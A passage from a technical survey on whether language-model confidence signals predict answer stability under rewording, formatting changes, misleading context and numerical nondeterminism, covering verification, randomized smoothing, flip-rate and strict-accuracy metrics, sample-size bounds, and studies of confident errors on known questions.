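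One verification program takes two copies of a network, feeds them neighbouring inputs, and searches for a pair with different answers, at least one of them with confidence above a set threshold. For a small network that rated credit applicants, it found such pairs when the threshold was below 0.7 and proved that none existed above 0.75. For a network that predicted reoffending, the perturbation was a change in the person's ethnicity. The program reported a violation even at a threshold of 0.99, and proved that there were none only at 0.999. A threshold high enough to guarantee stability for one network may therefore be too low for another.

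Some of the reported violations may not be real. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier program often raised false alarms because it approximated confidence too coarsely. The false alarms don't affect the program's proofs, but they leave the violation at 0.99 in doubt.

The 2026 paper also proposes a weaker condition that suits a gate better, under which a flip counts only if both answers are confident. If a gate rejects everything below 0.8 and a few changed pixels turn "dog" at 0.95 into "cat" at 0.60, the gate will reject the wrong answer. For a network that recognises physical activities from 561 sensor readings, the new program proved the weaker condition at a threshold of 0.9 in about 11 seconds, but couldn't settle the stricter one in two hours. At 0.6 it found a real violation of the weaker condition.

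The cirrhosis case violates even this weaker condition, since GPT-5.1 was confident in both of its answers. But nobody can run such a proof on GPT-5.1. The largest network Athavale and colleagues verified had 500 hidden units, whereas large language models have billions of parameters.

### Randomized smoothing

Instead of analysing a network's sensitivity, one can build a new classifier with a known sensitivity on top of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding random noise to an image many times, classifying each noisy copy, and taking the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ at each pixel. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that get the top answer and pB the share that get the runner-up. They prove that the majority answer can't change within a distance of

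R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16. If pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, with the same σ, R is 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two neighbouring images overlap heavily, so their vote shares can't differ by much. Brau and colleagues show that the formula is another case of m/L. If one treats Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) as the scores, the gap between them can change by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. In the example, m is 4.65 and L is 4, which again gives 1.16. Since L is the same for every input, equal vote shares carry equal guarantees, which ordinary confidence doesn't offer. (The real margins may still differ, because each can be larger than its guarantee.)

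The guarantee takes a lot of computation because a finite number of votes gives only a lower limit on pA, not its exact value. If every vote agrees and the required certainty is 99.9%, ten votes show only that pA is above 0.501, which guarantees almost no distance. A hundred votes guarantee a distance of 1.5σ, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing 4σ takes about 100,000.

The procedure abstains if the leading answer isn't clearly ahead in votes. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. Stronger noise allows guarantees at larger distances but lowers accuracy. The best classifier for a distance of 0.5 was right on 67% of images, and was right with a guarantee out to that distance on 49%. For a distance of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

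### Why the guarantee does not cover rewording

Self-consistency is also a vote share, but it can't be used in the formula for R because its votes all come from one fixed prompt, and the guarantee is about neighbouring inputs.

Adding noise to the prompt itself is also difficult because Gaussian noise can't be applied directly to words, so researchers have used discrete changes instead. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) randomly masks or replaces tokens, and *CluCERT* (2025) substitutes synonyms. Masking yields a guarantee against a limited number of token changes, which is useful against someone who tampers with a few words. But that limit is unsuitable for paraphrases, because the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the meaning has changed.

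An operator could instead generate many paraphrases of each question and take a vote on the answers. If two wordings led to the same mix of paraphrases, the majority answer would be the same for both. If the mixes overlapped by 95%, the vote shares could differ by at most 5 percentage points. But the operator would need to know the overlap for every wording a user might choose. With Gaussian noise, a formula gives the overlap from σ and the distance between the inputs, but there is no such formula for a program that writes paraphrases.

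The simpler m/L guarantee isn't available either. Nearly all current language models use attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite L, and they know of no attention-based model with guarantees comparable to those for image networks. For rewordings, then, an operator has to rely on tests.

### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

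A language model's answers to a question can vary between repeated runs of the same prompt, which self-consistency measures, or between phrasings of the question. If the answer is a single token, such as an option letter, the share of runs that give it estimates its probability. More runs therefore give a more precise estimate of the gap m, but they do not measure how far m would move under another phrasing.

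Suppose someone asks a question in ten phrasings, and the model answers each with a self-consistency of 1.0. On eight phrasings it always answers A, and on two it always answers B. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that answer A on phrasing i, and p the average over all ten, which here is 0.8. The total variance is p(1 − p) = 0.16, and it splits exactly into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

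The average on the right is the variation within prompts, and the other term is the variation between them. In this example the variation within prompts is zero, so all 0.16 lies between them. Other models could answer A just as often overall and have a very different split:

| Share of runs that answer A | Overall share | Within prompts | Between prompts | Phrasings that pass a gate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
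| 1.0 on eight phrasings, 0 on two | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | All ten, two of them with answer B |
| 1.0 on five phrasings, 0.6 on five | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.04 | Five, all with answer A |
| 0.8 on all ten phrasings | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | None |

If A is correct, a gate on self-consistency works in the last two rows. In the first row it lets every answer through, and one phrasing in five gets a wrong answer with perfect confidence. Running the same prompt another thousand times wouldn't help. Trying other phrasings would help, but one may not be enough. Someone who starts with a phrasing that gives A has a 22% chance of seeing B after trying one other phrasing at random, and a 58% chance after trying three.

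*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats phrasings and repeated runs as separate sources of error, each of which shrinks only with averaging over more of that source. With k phrasings and n runs of each, the variance of the average answer is roughly B/k + W/(kn), where B is the variation between phrasings and W is the variation between runs of the same phrasing, so increasing n doesn't reduce the B/k term.

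An evaluator has to vary one thing at a time to separate the two parts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one prompt with 10 random seeds, then 30 wordings with the sampling temperature at zero, which largely removes the randomness in token choice. If an evaluator instead ran ten phrasings once each with sampling left on, a result of eight As and two Bs could come from any row of the table. Testoni and Calixto's version of semantic entropy, which reshuffles the answer options, mixes the two kinds of variation in this way. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its figure for variation between prompts as an upper bound because some sampling noise may remain in it.

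*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) interprets variation across paraphrases of a prompt as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and variation across runs of the same prompt as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. It argues that a well-calibrated model should vary little across paraphrases, since they should lead to similar answers. That seems right, but variation across runs can also come from a lack of knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't know an obscure person's birth year may give a different year on every run of the same prompt.

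How much of the variation comes from the prompt and how much from repeated runs also depends heavily on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared outputs across prompts, models and repeated runs. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%. These were creative tasks without correct answers, so the percentages themselves don't carry over to factual or medical questions.

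## Choosing perturbations and measuring output stability

To measure output stability, a tester gives a system several versions of the same question and counts how often the answer changes. The result depends heavily on which versions the tester picks, so the procedure starts with a list of changes that are likely in use. For a system that answers clinical questions, the list might look like this:

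| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Pneumothorax" becomes "collapsed lung" |
| Formatting | A list of symptoms becomes a paragraph |
| Option order | The correct diagnosis moves from option A to option D |
| Irrelevant context | The note mentions where the patient parked |
| Misleading context | A colleague's message suggests the wrong diagnosis |
| Numerical noise | The same prompt runs on different hardware |
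| Altered tool results | A database times out, or returns dates in another format |

Not every row applies to every system. Option order matters only for multiple-choice questions, and tool results matter only for systems that use other software. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that real users correct themselves mid-task and tools sometimes return only part of their data.

It is hard to guess which changes will do the most damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer service tasks. They reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Most models performed well despite the failed tools and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording.

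No simple scale measures how small a change to a text is, so a tester can ask whether the change could easily happen in use. For numbers, the tester can compare the change with measurement error. If repeated potassium tests on one blood sample differ by 0.1, a change from 4.1 to 4.2 is small, and a diagnosis that switches because of it has little margin for error.

Misleading context affects some models much more than others. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models counterarguments to answers they had got right, and the rates at which they abandoned those answers differed by up to 80 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.1 was among the more stable models. An average over such counterarguments and ordinary rewordings would not accurately describe the effect of either, so testers should report each kind of change separately.

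### Writing and checking the variants

Testers usually have a language model write the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, with hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". They discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two questions asked for the same thing, and a separate program checked that each implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these automatic verdicts 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

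Even a few bad paraphrases can distort a stability estimate when flips are rare. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The share of questions on which the usual result differed from the original one fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 but barely changed for GPT-3.5, from 12.70% to 12.77%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain some of the stronger model's apparent instability, although the stricter check also left fewer paraphrases per question.

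Simple automatic checks can miss paraphrases that change the content of the original. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, checked that each paraphrase differed from the original and wasn't too short, but still found some that added or dropped information. He also chose a paraphrasing model from a different family than the answering model, so that the answering model would not benefit from a familiar style.

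Paraphrasing involves a trade-off between variety and accuracy. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 98.7% of paraphrases from the model Qwen3-8B kept the original meaning, but many were close to copies. Qwen2.5-3B varied its wording much more, but kept the meaning only 64.7% of the time. Near-copies make a system look more stable than it is, and changes in meaning make it look less stable. DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning 96.4% of the time and varied its wording almost as much as Qwen2.5-3B.

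Other perturbations need different checks. A tester who reorders the answer options must also update the answer key. If a tester adds supposedly irrelevant context to a clinical case, a clinician should confirm that it is irrelevant.

### Flip rate and strict accuracy

The tester runs every version of each question and groups the answers by meaning, so that "0.25" and "1/4" count as the same. The flip rate is the share of perturbed versions whose answer differs in meaning from the answer to the original. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly on every version, including the original.

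Suppose a tester writes five variants of each of four questions:

| Question | Answer to original | Correct variants | Variants with a changed answer | Correct on every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Correct | 3 | 2 | No |
| 3 | Wrong | 2 | 2 | No |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | 5 | No |

The system's answers are unstable, with a flip rate of 9 out of 20 (45%) and strict accuracy of only 25%. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this because it is 50% on both the original questions and the variants. Question 4 adds five flips without affecting accuracy, because the system moves from one wrong answer to another.

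Real models show the same pattern, as GPT-3.5 did in the earlier example from Faghih and colleagues. They also tested three other OpenAI models and nine open ones, using questions from two factual sets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical sets, GSM8K and MATH-500. They compared the result on the original wording with the most common result across all the wordings, rather than counting flips on individual variants. The table gives some of their percentages for the factual questions. Each result is either correct or not correct, so declining to answer counts as not correct.

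| Model and question set | Accuracy on original wording | Accuracy of most common result | Correct results that became incorrect | Incorrect results that became correct | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 11.3 | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 52.3 | 52.7 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
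| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 81.8 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 69.8 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, but it lost about 45 correct answers and gained about 46 out of 1,040 questions. Its strict accuracy was 13.3 points below its ordinary accuracy, so about a third of the questions it got right on the original wording were ones it got wrong on at least one other. It got 49.2% of the questions right on at least one wording, which suggests that it often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it reliably.

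The gap between ordinary and strict accuracy is less clear for mathematics, because the paper gives two values for strict accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, ordinary accuracy is 94.0%, while strict accuracy is given as both 70.0% and 87.2%.

Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of output stability. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness to rewording as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. By that formula, GPT-4.1 would score 0.98 on SimpleQA. A flip rate alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether the changes made the answers worse. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of perturbation changed about 19.5% of answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points for one and 8 for the other.

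Strict accuracy also depends on the number of versions of each question. If a system has an independent 98% chance of answering each version correctly, it gets all of them right 90% of the time with five versions, but only 67% of the time with 20. Strict accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if the number of versions is the same.

Neither measure detects answers that almost changed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* examined 50 open models and found that trivial changes to a prompt can greatly alter how its words combine to produce the output score, even when the output stays the same. A tester with access to token probabilities should record how close each answer came to changing.

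### Numerical noise

An answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that outputs from commercial services vary even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token and so should give identical outputs for identical prompts.

Identical requests to a model can produce different outputs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions, so an answer may depend on how many other people are using the service. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines researchers sent 1,000 identical requests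 to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters produced diverging outputs on over 90% of the problems in MATH500 when it used a common 16-bit number format, but on only 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

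The runs diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model then continued from a different word, and the reasoning in the two runs could drift further apart with every step. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models are less sensitive to this noise when their token probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

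Different text doesn't always mean a different answer. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 setups, although individual answers could again have changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right without moving the average much. On AIME'24, a harder set of only 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was about 9 points, or roughly three problems.

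An operator who runs the model can remove most of this noise, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Customers of a commercial service often have less control. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that OpenAI's service rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, and that DeepSeek's accepts the setting but ignores it.

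The tester should also run the unchanged prompt several times as a control, because outputs can vary even when the prompt doesn't. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs from GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero was 0.57 with perturbed prompts and 0.24 with exact repeats. Without the control, a tester would have attributed all of the variation to the perturbations. These figures count any difference in text, not just changed answers (flips), but the same control works for flips.

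### Changes that should alter the answer

A system that ignores its input can pass every test described so far, so the tester also needs versions of a question in which a small change makes a different answer correct. For a question about antibiotics, one version might include a penicillin allergy and another might rule it out. A system that recommends amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, in both cases is stable because it fails to account for the allergy.

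In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a set for newer models. Their main prompts ask whether to deal first with a person or animal at little risk or with an object about to be damaged. In one, a healthy cat jumps from a table onto a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor. In the reversed version, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone and the cup falls towards a padded box.

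GPT-5.6 Sol chose the side at greater physical risk in 69% of its responses to the main prompts and 100% of its responses to the reversed ones. A model that always chose the living creature would also score 100% on the reversed prompts, but 0% on the main ones. Only the two results together show that GPT-5.6 Sol was responding to the facts, though not reliably. (Li and colleagues don't treat either choice as morally correct, so these are not accuracy figures.)

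A strict way to combine the two kinds of test is to credit the system on a question only if it keeps its answer under every harmless change and switches to the new correct answer under every relevant one. These requirements correspond to the two tests of a margin for error described earlier.

### Random, worst-case and likely changes

A tester can draw variants at random or search for ones that cause errors. Random variants let the tester estimate how often ordinary users will see an answer flip, provided the variants resemble what users write. A search is better if an attacker can try many wordings, or if even one failure would be unacceptable.

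Yu and colleagues trained a model to write faithful paraphrases that cause errors, using a small model's mistakes as feedback. They then tried it on questions that other models had answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 answer wrongly 9.9% of the time. With five paraphrases per question, at least one caused an error on 26.0% of questions. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%.

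GPT-5's 9.9% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary rewording, because the paraphrases came from a generator trained to cause errors. On TruthfulQA, one paraphrase from this generator turned 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 34% for one paraphrase from Qwen2.5-3B without that training. The 26.0% is a lower bound on the worst case, because a sixth paraphrase could raise it but not lower it.

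To estimate the flip rate in deployment, a tester can weight each kind of change by how often it occurs. Suppose ordinary rewording affects 80% of questions and flips 5% of those answers, unusual formatting affects 15% and flips 10%, and misleading context affects 5% and flips 60%. The weighted flip rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 8.5%. A plain average of the three rates would be 25%.

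Reliability engineers call the distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no fixed profile, because they may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The weights are therefore rough estimates that an operator should update from records of actual use. Faghih and colleagues note that people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect and fluency. A weighted average can hide a high flip rate for a particular group of these users.

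### How many variants are enough

If a tester tries n variants of a question and the answer never changes, the true flip rate may still be well above zero. Let q be the true flip rate. The chance that n independent variants all leave the answer unchanged is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the flip rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an answer stays the same across n variants, the 95% upper bound on its flip rate is approximately 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. With 20 stable variants, the approximation gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%. With five, the exact bound is 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 stable variants. The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so an answer that stays the same across 20 variants may never flip, but the test can't rule out a flip rate near 15%.

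Testing many questions with one variant each bounds the average flip rate with less computation. If 1,000 randomly chosen questions produced no flips, the average would be below about 0.3%. That would be reassuring about the system as a whole, but a few of its answers could still be very fragile.

The formula also assumes that the variants are independent samples of what users would write, but paraphrases from one generator aren't, because they tend to repeat the same words and sentence patterns. Suppose a generator writes 20 paraphrases using only four sentence patterns, and the answer depends only on the pattern. The tester then has four observations, not 20, and the upper bound is 53%. Requesting all 20 in a single reply adds another dependence, since earlier paraphrases can influence later ones. Separate requests avoid this, but the bound then applies only to wordings that this generator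 would produce.

In Yu and colleagues' results for GPT-5, failures on different paraphrases of the same question were far from independent. If every question had the same 9.9% chance of failing on each paraphrase, and the failures were independent, about 41% of questions would fail on at least one of five paraphrases. The actual figure was 26.0%, so failures were concentrated on certain questions. Some questions may be more fragile, or the five paraphrases of a question may have been too alike. The two rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

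Many of Li and colleagues' 285 main prompts differ only in details such as the species of animal, so their confidence intervals treat the 34 underlying situations as the independent units. For a test with no failures, going from 285 units to 34 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on the reversed prompts came from 40 responses, four to each of ten prompts. With at most ten independent cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is at least 26%.

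Generating paraphrases with several models helps check that a result doesn't depend on one model's phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) repeated its experiment with paraphrases from Claude, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5, and its main result held for all three. But different models may phrase questions similarly because they are trained on much of the same text. Real users' own questions are a better sample, if an operator can collect enough of them and check which ones mean the same thing.

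## Testing whether confidence tracks stability

Once a tester knows which answers flip, the next step is to check whether the confidence signal distinguishes them from stable answers. Averages over a whole model, such as those Alkaeed and colleagues reported, can't show this, because a gate compares answers from a single model.

### The flip rate above the threshold

A gate lets through only answers whose confidence meets its threshold, so the operator needs to know the flip rate among those answers. To measure it, a tester records the model's confidence on the original wording of each question, excludes answers below the threshold, and runs perturbed versions of the remaining questions.

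This flip rate can be high even when confidence and stability are closely related overall. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and one perturbed version of each question.

| Confidence | Answers from each system | Flips, system A | Flips, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 300 | 30 (10%) | 3 (1%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 120 (40%) |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
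| Below 0.5 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 60 (30%) |

In system A, the flip rate rises steadily as confidence falls. The AUROC is 0.80 for system A and 0.66 for system B. This is the chance that a randomly chosen stable answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen flipped one, with answers in the same row counted as ties. But a gate set at 0.9 lets through 300 answers from each system, and 30 of system A's flip, compared with 3 of system B's. System A's AUROC also reflects how well its scores sort answers that the gate would withhold anyway.

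The flip rate among answers above the confidence threshold is easily confused with the share of flips that had high confidence. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 answers clear the threshold and are accepted. If 100 answers flip, including 40 accepted ones, then 40% of flips were confident, but only 0.5% of accepted answers flipped. If 2,000 answers flip, including 800 accepted ones, the share of confident flips is still 40%, but 10% of accepted answers flipped. Some of the most alarming published figures are shares of flips that had high confidence.

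The tester should also record the confidence score of each changed answer, since a change does less harm if the score is low enough for the system to withhold the new answer.

### Prompt sensitivity and confidence

The main early evidence in favour of confidence comes from a study of prompt styles. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, tested eight open models with 12 prompts per question. Some prompts assigned the model a role, for example, and some added an emotional appeal. The sensitivity score for a question is the share of prompt pairs in which the model is right on one prompt and wrong on the other. If the model is right on k of the 12 prompts, the score is

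S = k(12 − k)/66

because 12 prompts form 66 pairs. One wrong answer among the 12 gives a score of 0.17, three give 0.41, and six give the maximum of 0.55.

For three of the models, Zhuo and colleagues compared this score with confidence on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the most likely answer token, averaged over the 12 prompts, and sorted the questions into four bands by sensitivity. By the formula above, each band corresponds to a number of prompts in the minority, which is two for a question that the model got right on ten prompts and wrong on two.

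| Prompts in the minority | Mistral-7B | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

In all three models, average confidence was highest on questions where the prompt made no difference to correctness. Zhuo and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that prompt sensitivity is fundamentally a reflection of the model's confidence. For Mistral-7B, the whole difference in average confidence is 0.07, and confidence was the same on questions where two prompts changed the result as on questions where the prompts split evenly. Another limitation is that the paper reports average confidence at each level of sensitivity, whereas deciding when to abstain requires the flip rate at each level of confidence.

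The measurement has two further limitations. The sensitivity score counts only changes in correctness, so a model that gives a different wrong option on every prompt scores 0, the same as one that is always right. The confidence figure is an average over all 12 prompts, and an operator who had run all 12 would already know whether the answer changes.

The study shows that a more accurate model can give less stable answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o solved 79.8% on average and had a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama-3-70B solved 70.8% and had a sensitivity of 0.07. GPT-4o was therefore about twice as likely to be right on one prompt and wrong on another. On the multiple-choice questions, adding examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, and the first example helped most.

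### Belief stability at equal probability

Later work confirms that confidence and stability are related, and gives a better idea of how much a model's confidence leaves out. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turned Leitgeb's theory of stable belief into a measurement. It tests a statement P that a model treats as true against every other statement the model doesn't reject. The stability of P is the share of those statements given which the probability of P stays above a threshold. If there are 200 such statements and the probability of P stays above the threshold given 150 of them, its stability is 0.75.

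A model might assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rate "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

To get these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using one probe for single statements and another for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". They then tried to predict each belief's stability from its probability alone, using a flexible curve. For the median model, probability accounted for 46% of the variation in stability for statements about the locations of cities, 39% for medical treatments and 47% for word definitions. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, because the same statements tended to be unusually fragile across models. Dies and colleagues caution that this agreement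 could come from the statements or the shared measurement method rather than from how the models organise their beliefs.

Their most relevant test compared beliefs with similar probabilities. They challenged each model repeatedly in conversation and measured how far each belief moved. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). This is direct evidence that beliefs with similar confidence can have different margins, and that the difference affects behaviour. However, the test doesn't measure how often answers flip, because a belief can move a long way without the answer changing. Pushback from a user is also harsher than a new wording.

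An earlier study from the same group is sometimes relevant to this question, but it varied the context given to the models. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 other sentences in front of the question. Some of these sentences were about famous fictional things, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and some were about invented things that no model could have read about, such as a city called Norminsk.

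The median model withdrew more of its correct judgements after unfamiliar sentences, which used invented names or words, than after fictional ones. It withdrew 51% or 53% of its correct judgements about real cities after sentences about invented cities, depending on how the researchers had built the names, and 27% after sentences about fictional cities. For word definitions, the figures were 49% or 67% with invented words and 34% with fictional ones.

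Dies and colleagues varied the familiarity of the inserted text, not the model's confidence, so these results can't show whether confident judgements survived more often. They might have, since the withdrawn statements often concerned obscure concepts (in 15 of the 21 models) or technical terms (in 12), where one would expect lower confidence. But this pattern came from an exploratory analysis in which another language model proposed the themes.

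### Confident errors on known questions

The strongest contrary evidence concerns questions that a model can answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model knows an answer, gets it wrong after a seemingly trivial change to the prompt, and is confident in the wrong answer. They call these cases CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". (A hallucination here is any factually wrong answer.)

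They took questions from two trivia-style sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly in all six runs, one without sampling randomness and five with it. They then put a short paragraph in front of each question. In one version, a child asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In the other, a student called Alice asks the questions and her friend Bob, who only needs to pass the test, tries his best.

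They computed three confidence signals for every answer: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for each signal at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as confident, depending on the model, signal and setting. Confidence in wrong answers was at least as high for Gemma-2-27B as for the smaller 9-billion-parameter version.

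These percentages are shares of errors, so judging a gate also requires knowing how common the errors were. Based on the counts that Simhi and colleagues give, the added paragraph made 2% to 11% of known answers wrong in base models, and 5% to 20% in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. The tuned version did worse than its base model in all 12 comparisons. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to avoid counting grading mistakes.

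Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct allow a rough estimate of how many errors a confidence gate would let through. With the child's paragraph in front of TriviaQA questions, the model gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 right ones, an error rate of 7.5%. It had earlier answered all of these questions correctly, so every error is a flip. About 20% of the wrong answers, or 268, had a token probability of at least 0.9. If all the right answers also cleared 0.9, the error rate among accepted answers would be 268/16,780, or 1.6%. If only half of them did, it would be 3.1%. A gate at 0.9 would remove most of the flips, but the remaining error rate could be far too high for medical use.

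In two of the six flips that Simhi and colleagues print, the answer counted as wrong is defensible. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, one model switched from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is arguably the better term. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, another switched from June Lockhart, who was in the original series, to Molly Parker, who was in the remake. A gate that accepted these answers would have done little harm.

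The Alice and Bob paragraph also gives a model playing Bob some reason to answer in a mediocre way, because it describes Bob as the weaker student and says that guessing is better than leaving a blank. The child's paragraph is a fairer test. The threshold for "certain" also differs by model. In the printed examples, the three base models had probabilities between 0.31 and 0.49, which any sensible gate would reject, while the three instruction-tuned models had probabilities between 0.89 and 0.99.

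Even so, the two paragraphs often produced confident errors on the same questions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under either paragraph had one under both, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. Some questions therefore seem prone to confident errors, and an operator who logged past errors might be able to identify those questions.

Simhi and colleagues also tested three signals for deciding when a model should abstain, and the one based on repeated sampling let through the most errors. That signal, which is related to self-consistency, measures how many different answers a model gives when it runs the same prompt repeatedly. If the model reliably gives the same wrong answer, the signal will show little variety.

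A follow-up supports the claim that the models had the knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) altered models' internal activations to push them towards correct answers. This reduced errors by as much as 22% on questions the models had otherwise answered correctly, but by less than 8% on unknown questions. The study reports confident errors despite knowledge at rates of 9% to 43%, and finds that some methods for preventing errors do well on average but fail disproportionately on these cases. A probe trained specifically to catch them did only 1% to 5% better than general methods.

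Models sometimes get known questions wrong without being confident in the wrong answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* found that in 16% to 47% of errors by instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the correct answer had substantial probability when the model committed to a wrong one. The share rose with model size, up to 72 billion parameters. A signal based on the gap between the top answers has some chance of catching these errors, but much less chance of catching a CHOKE error, where the wrong answer is much more probable than the others.

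### Perfect self-consistency under interference

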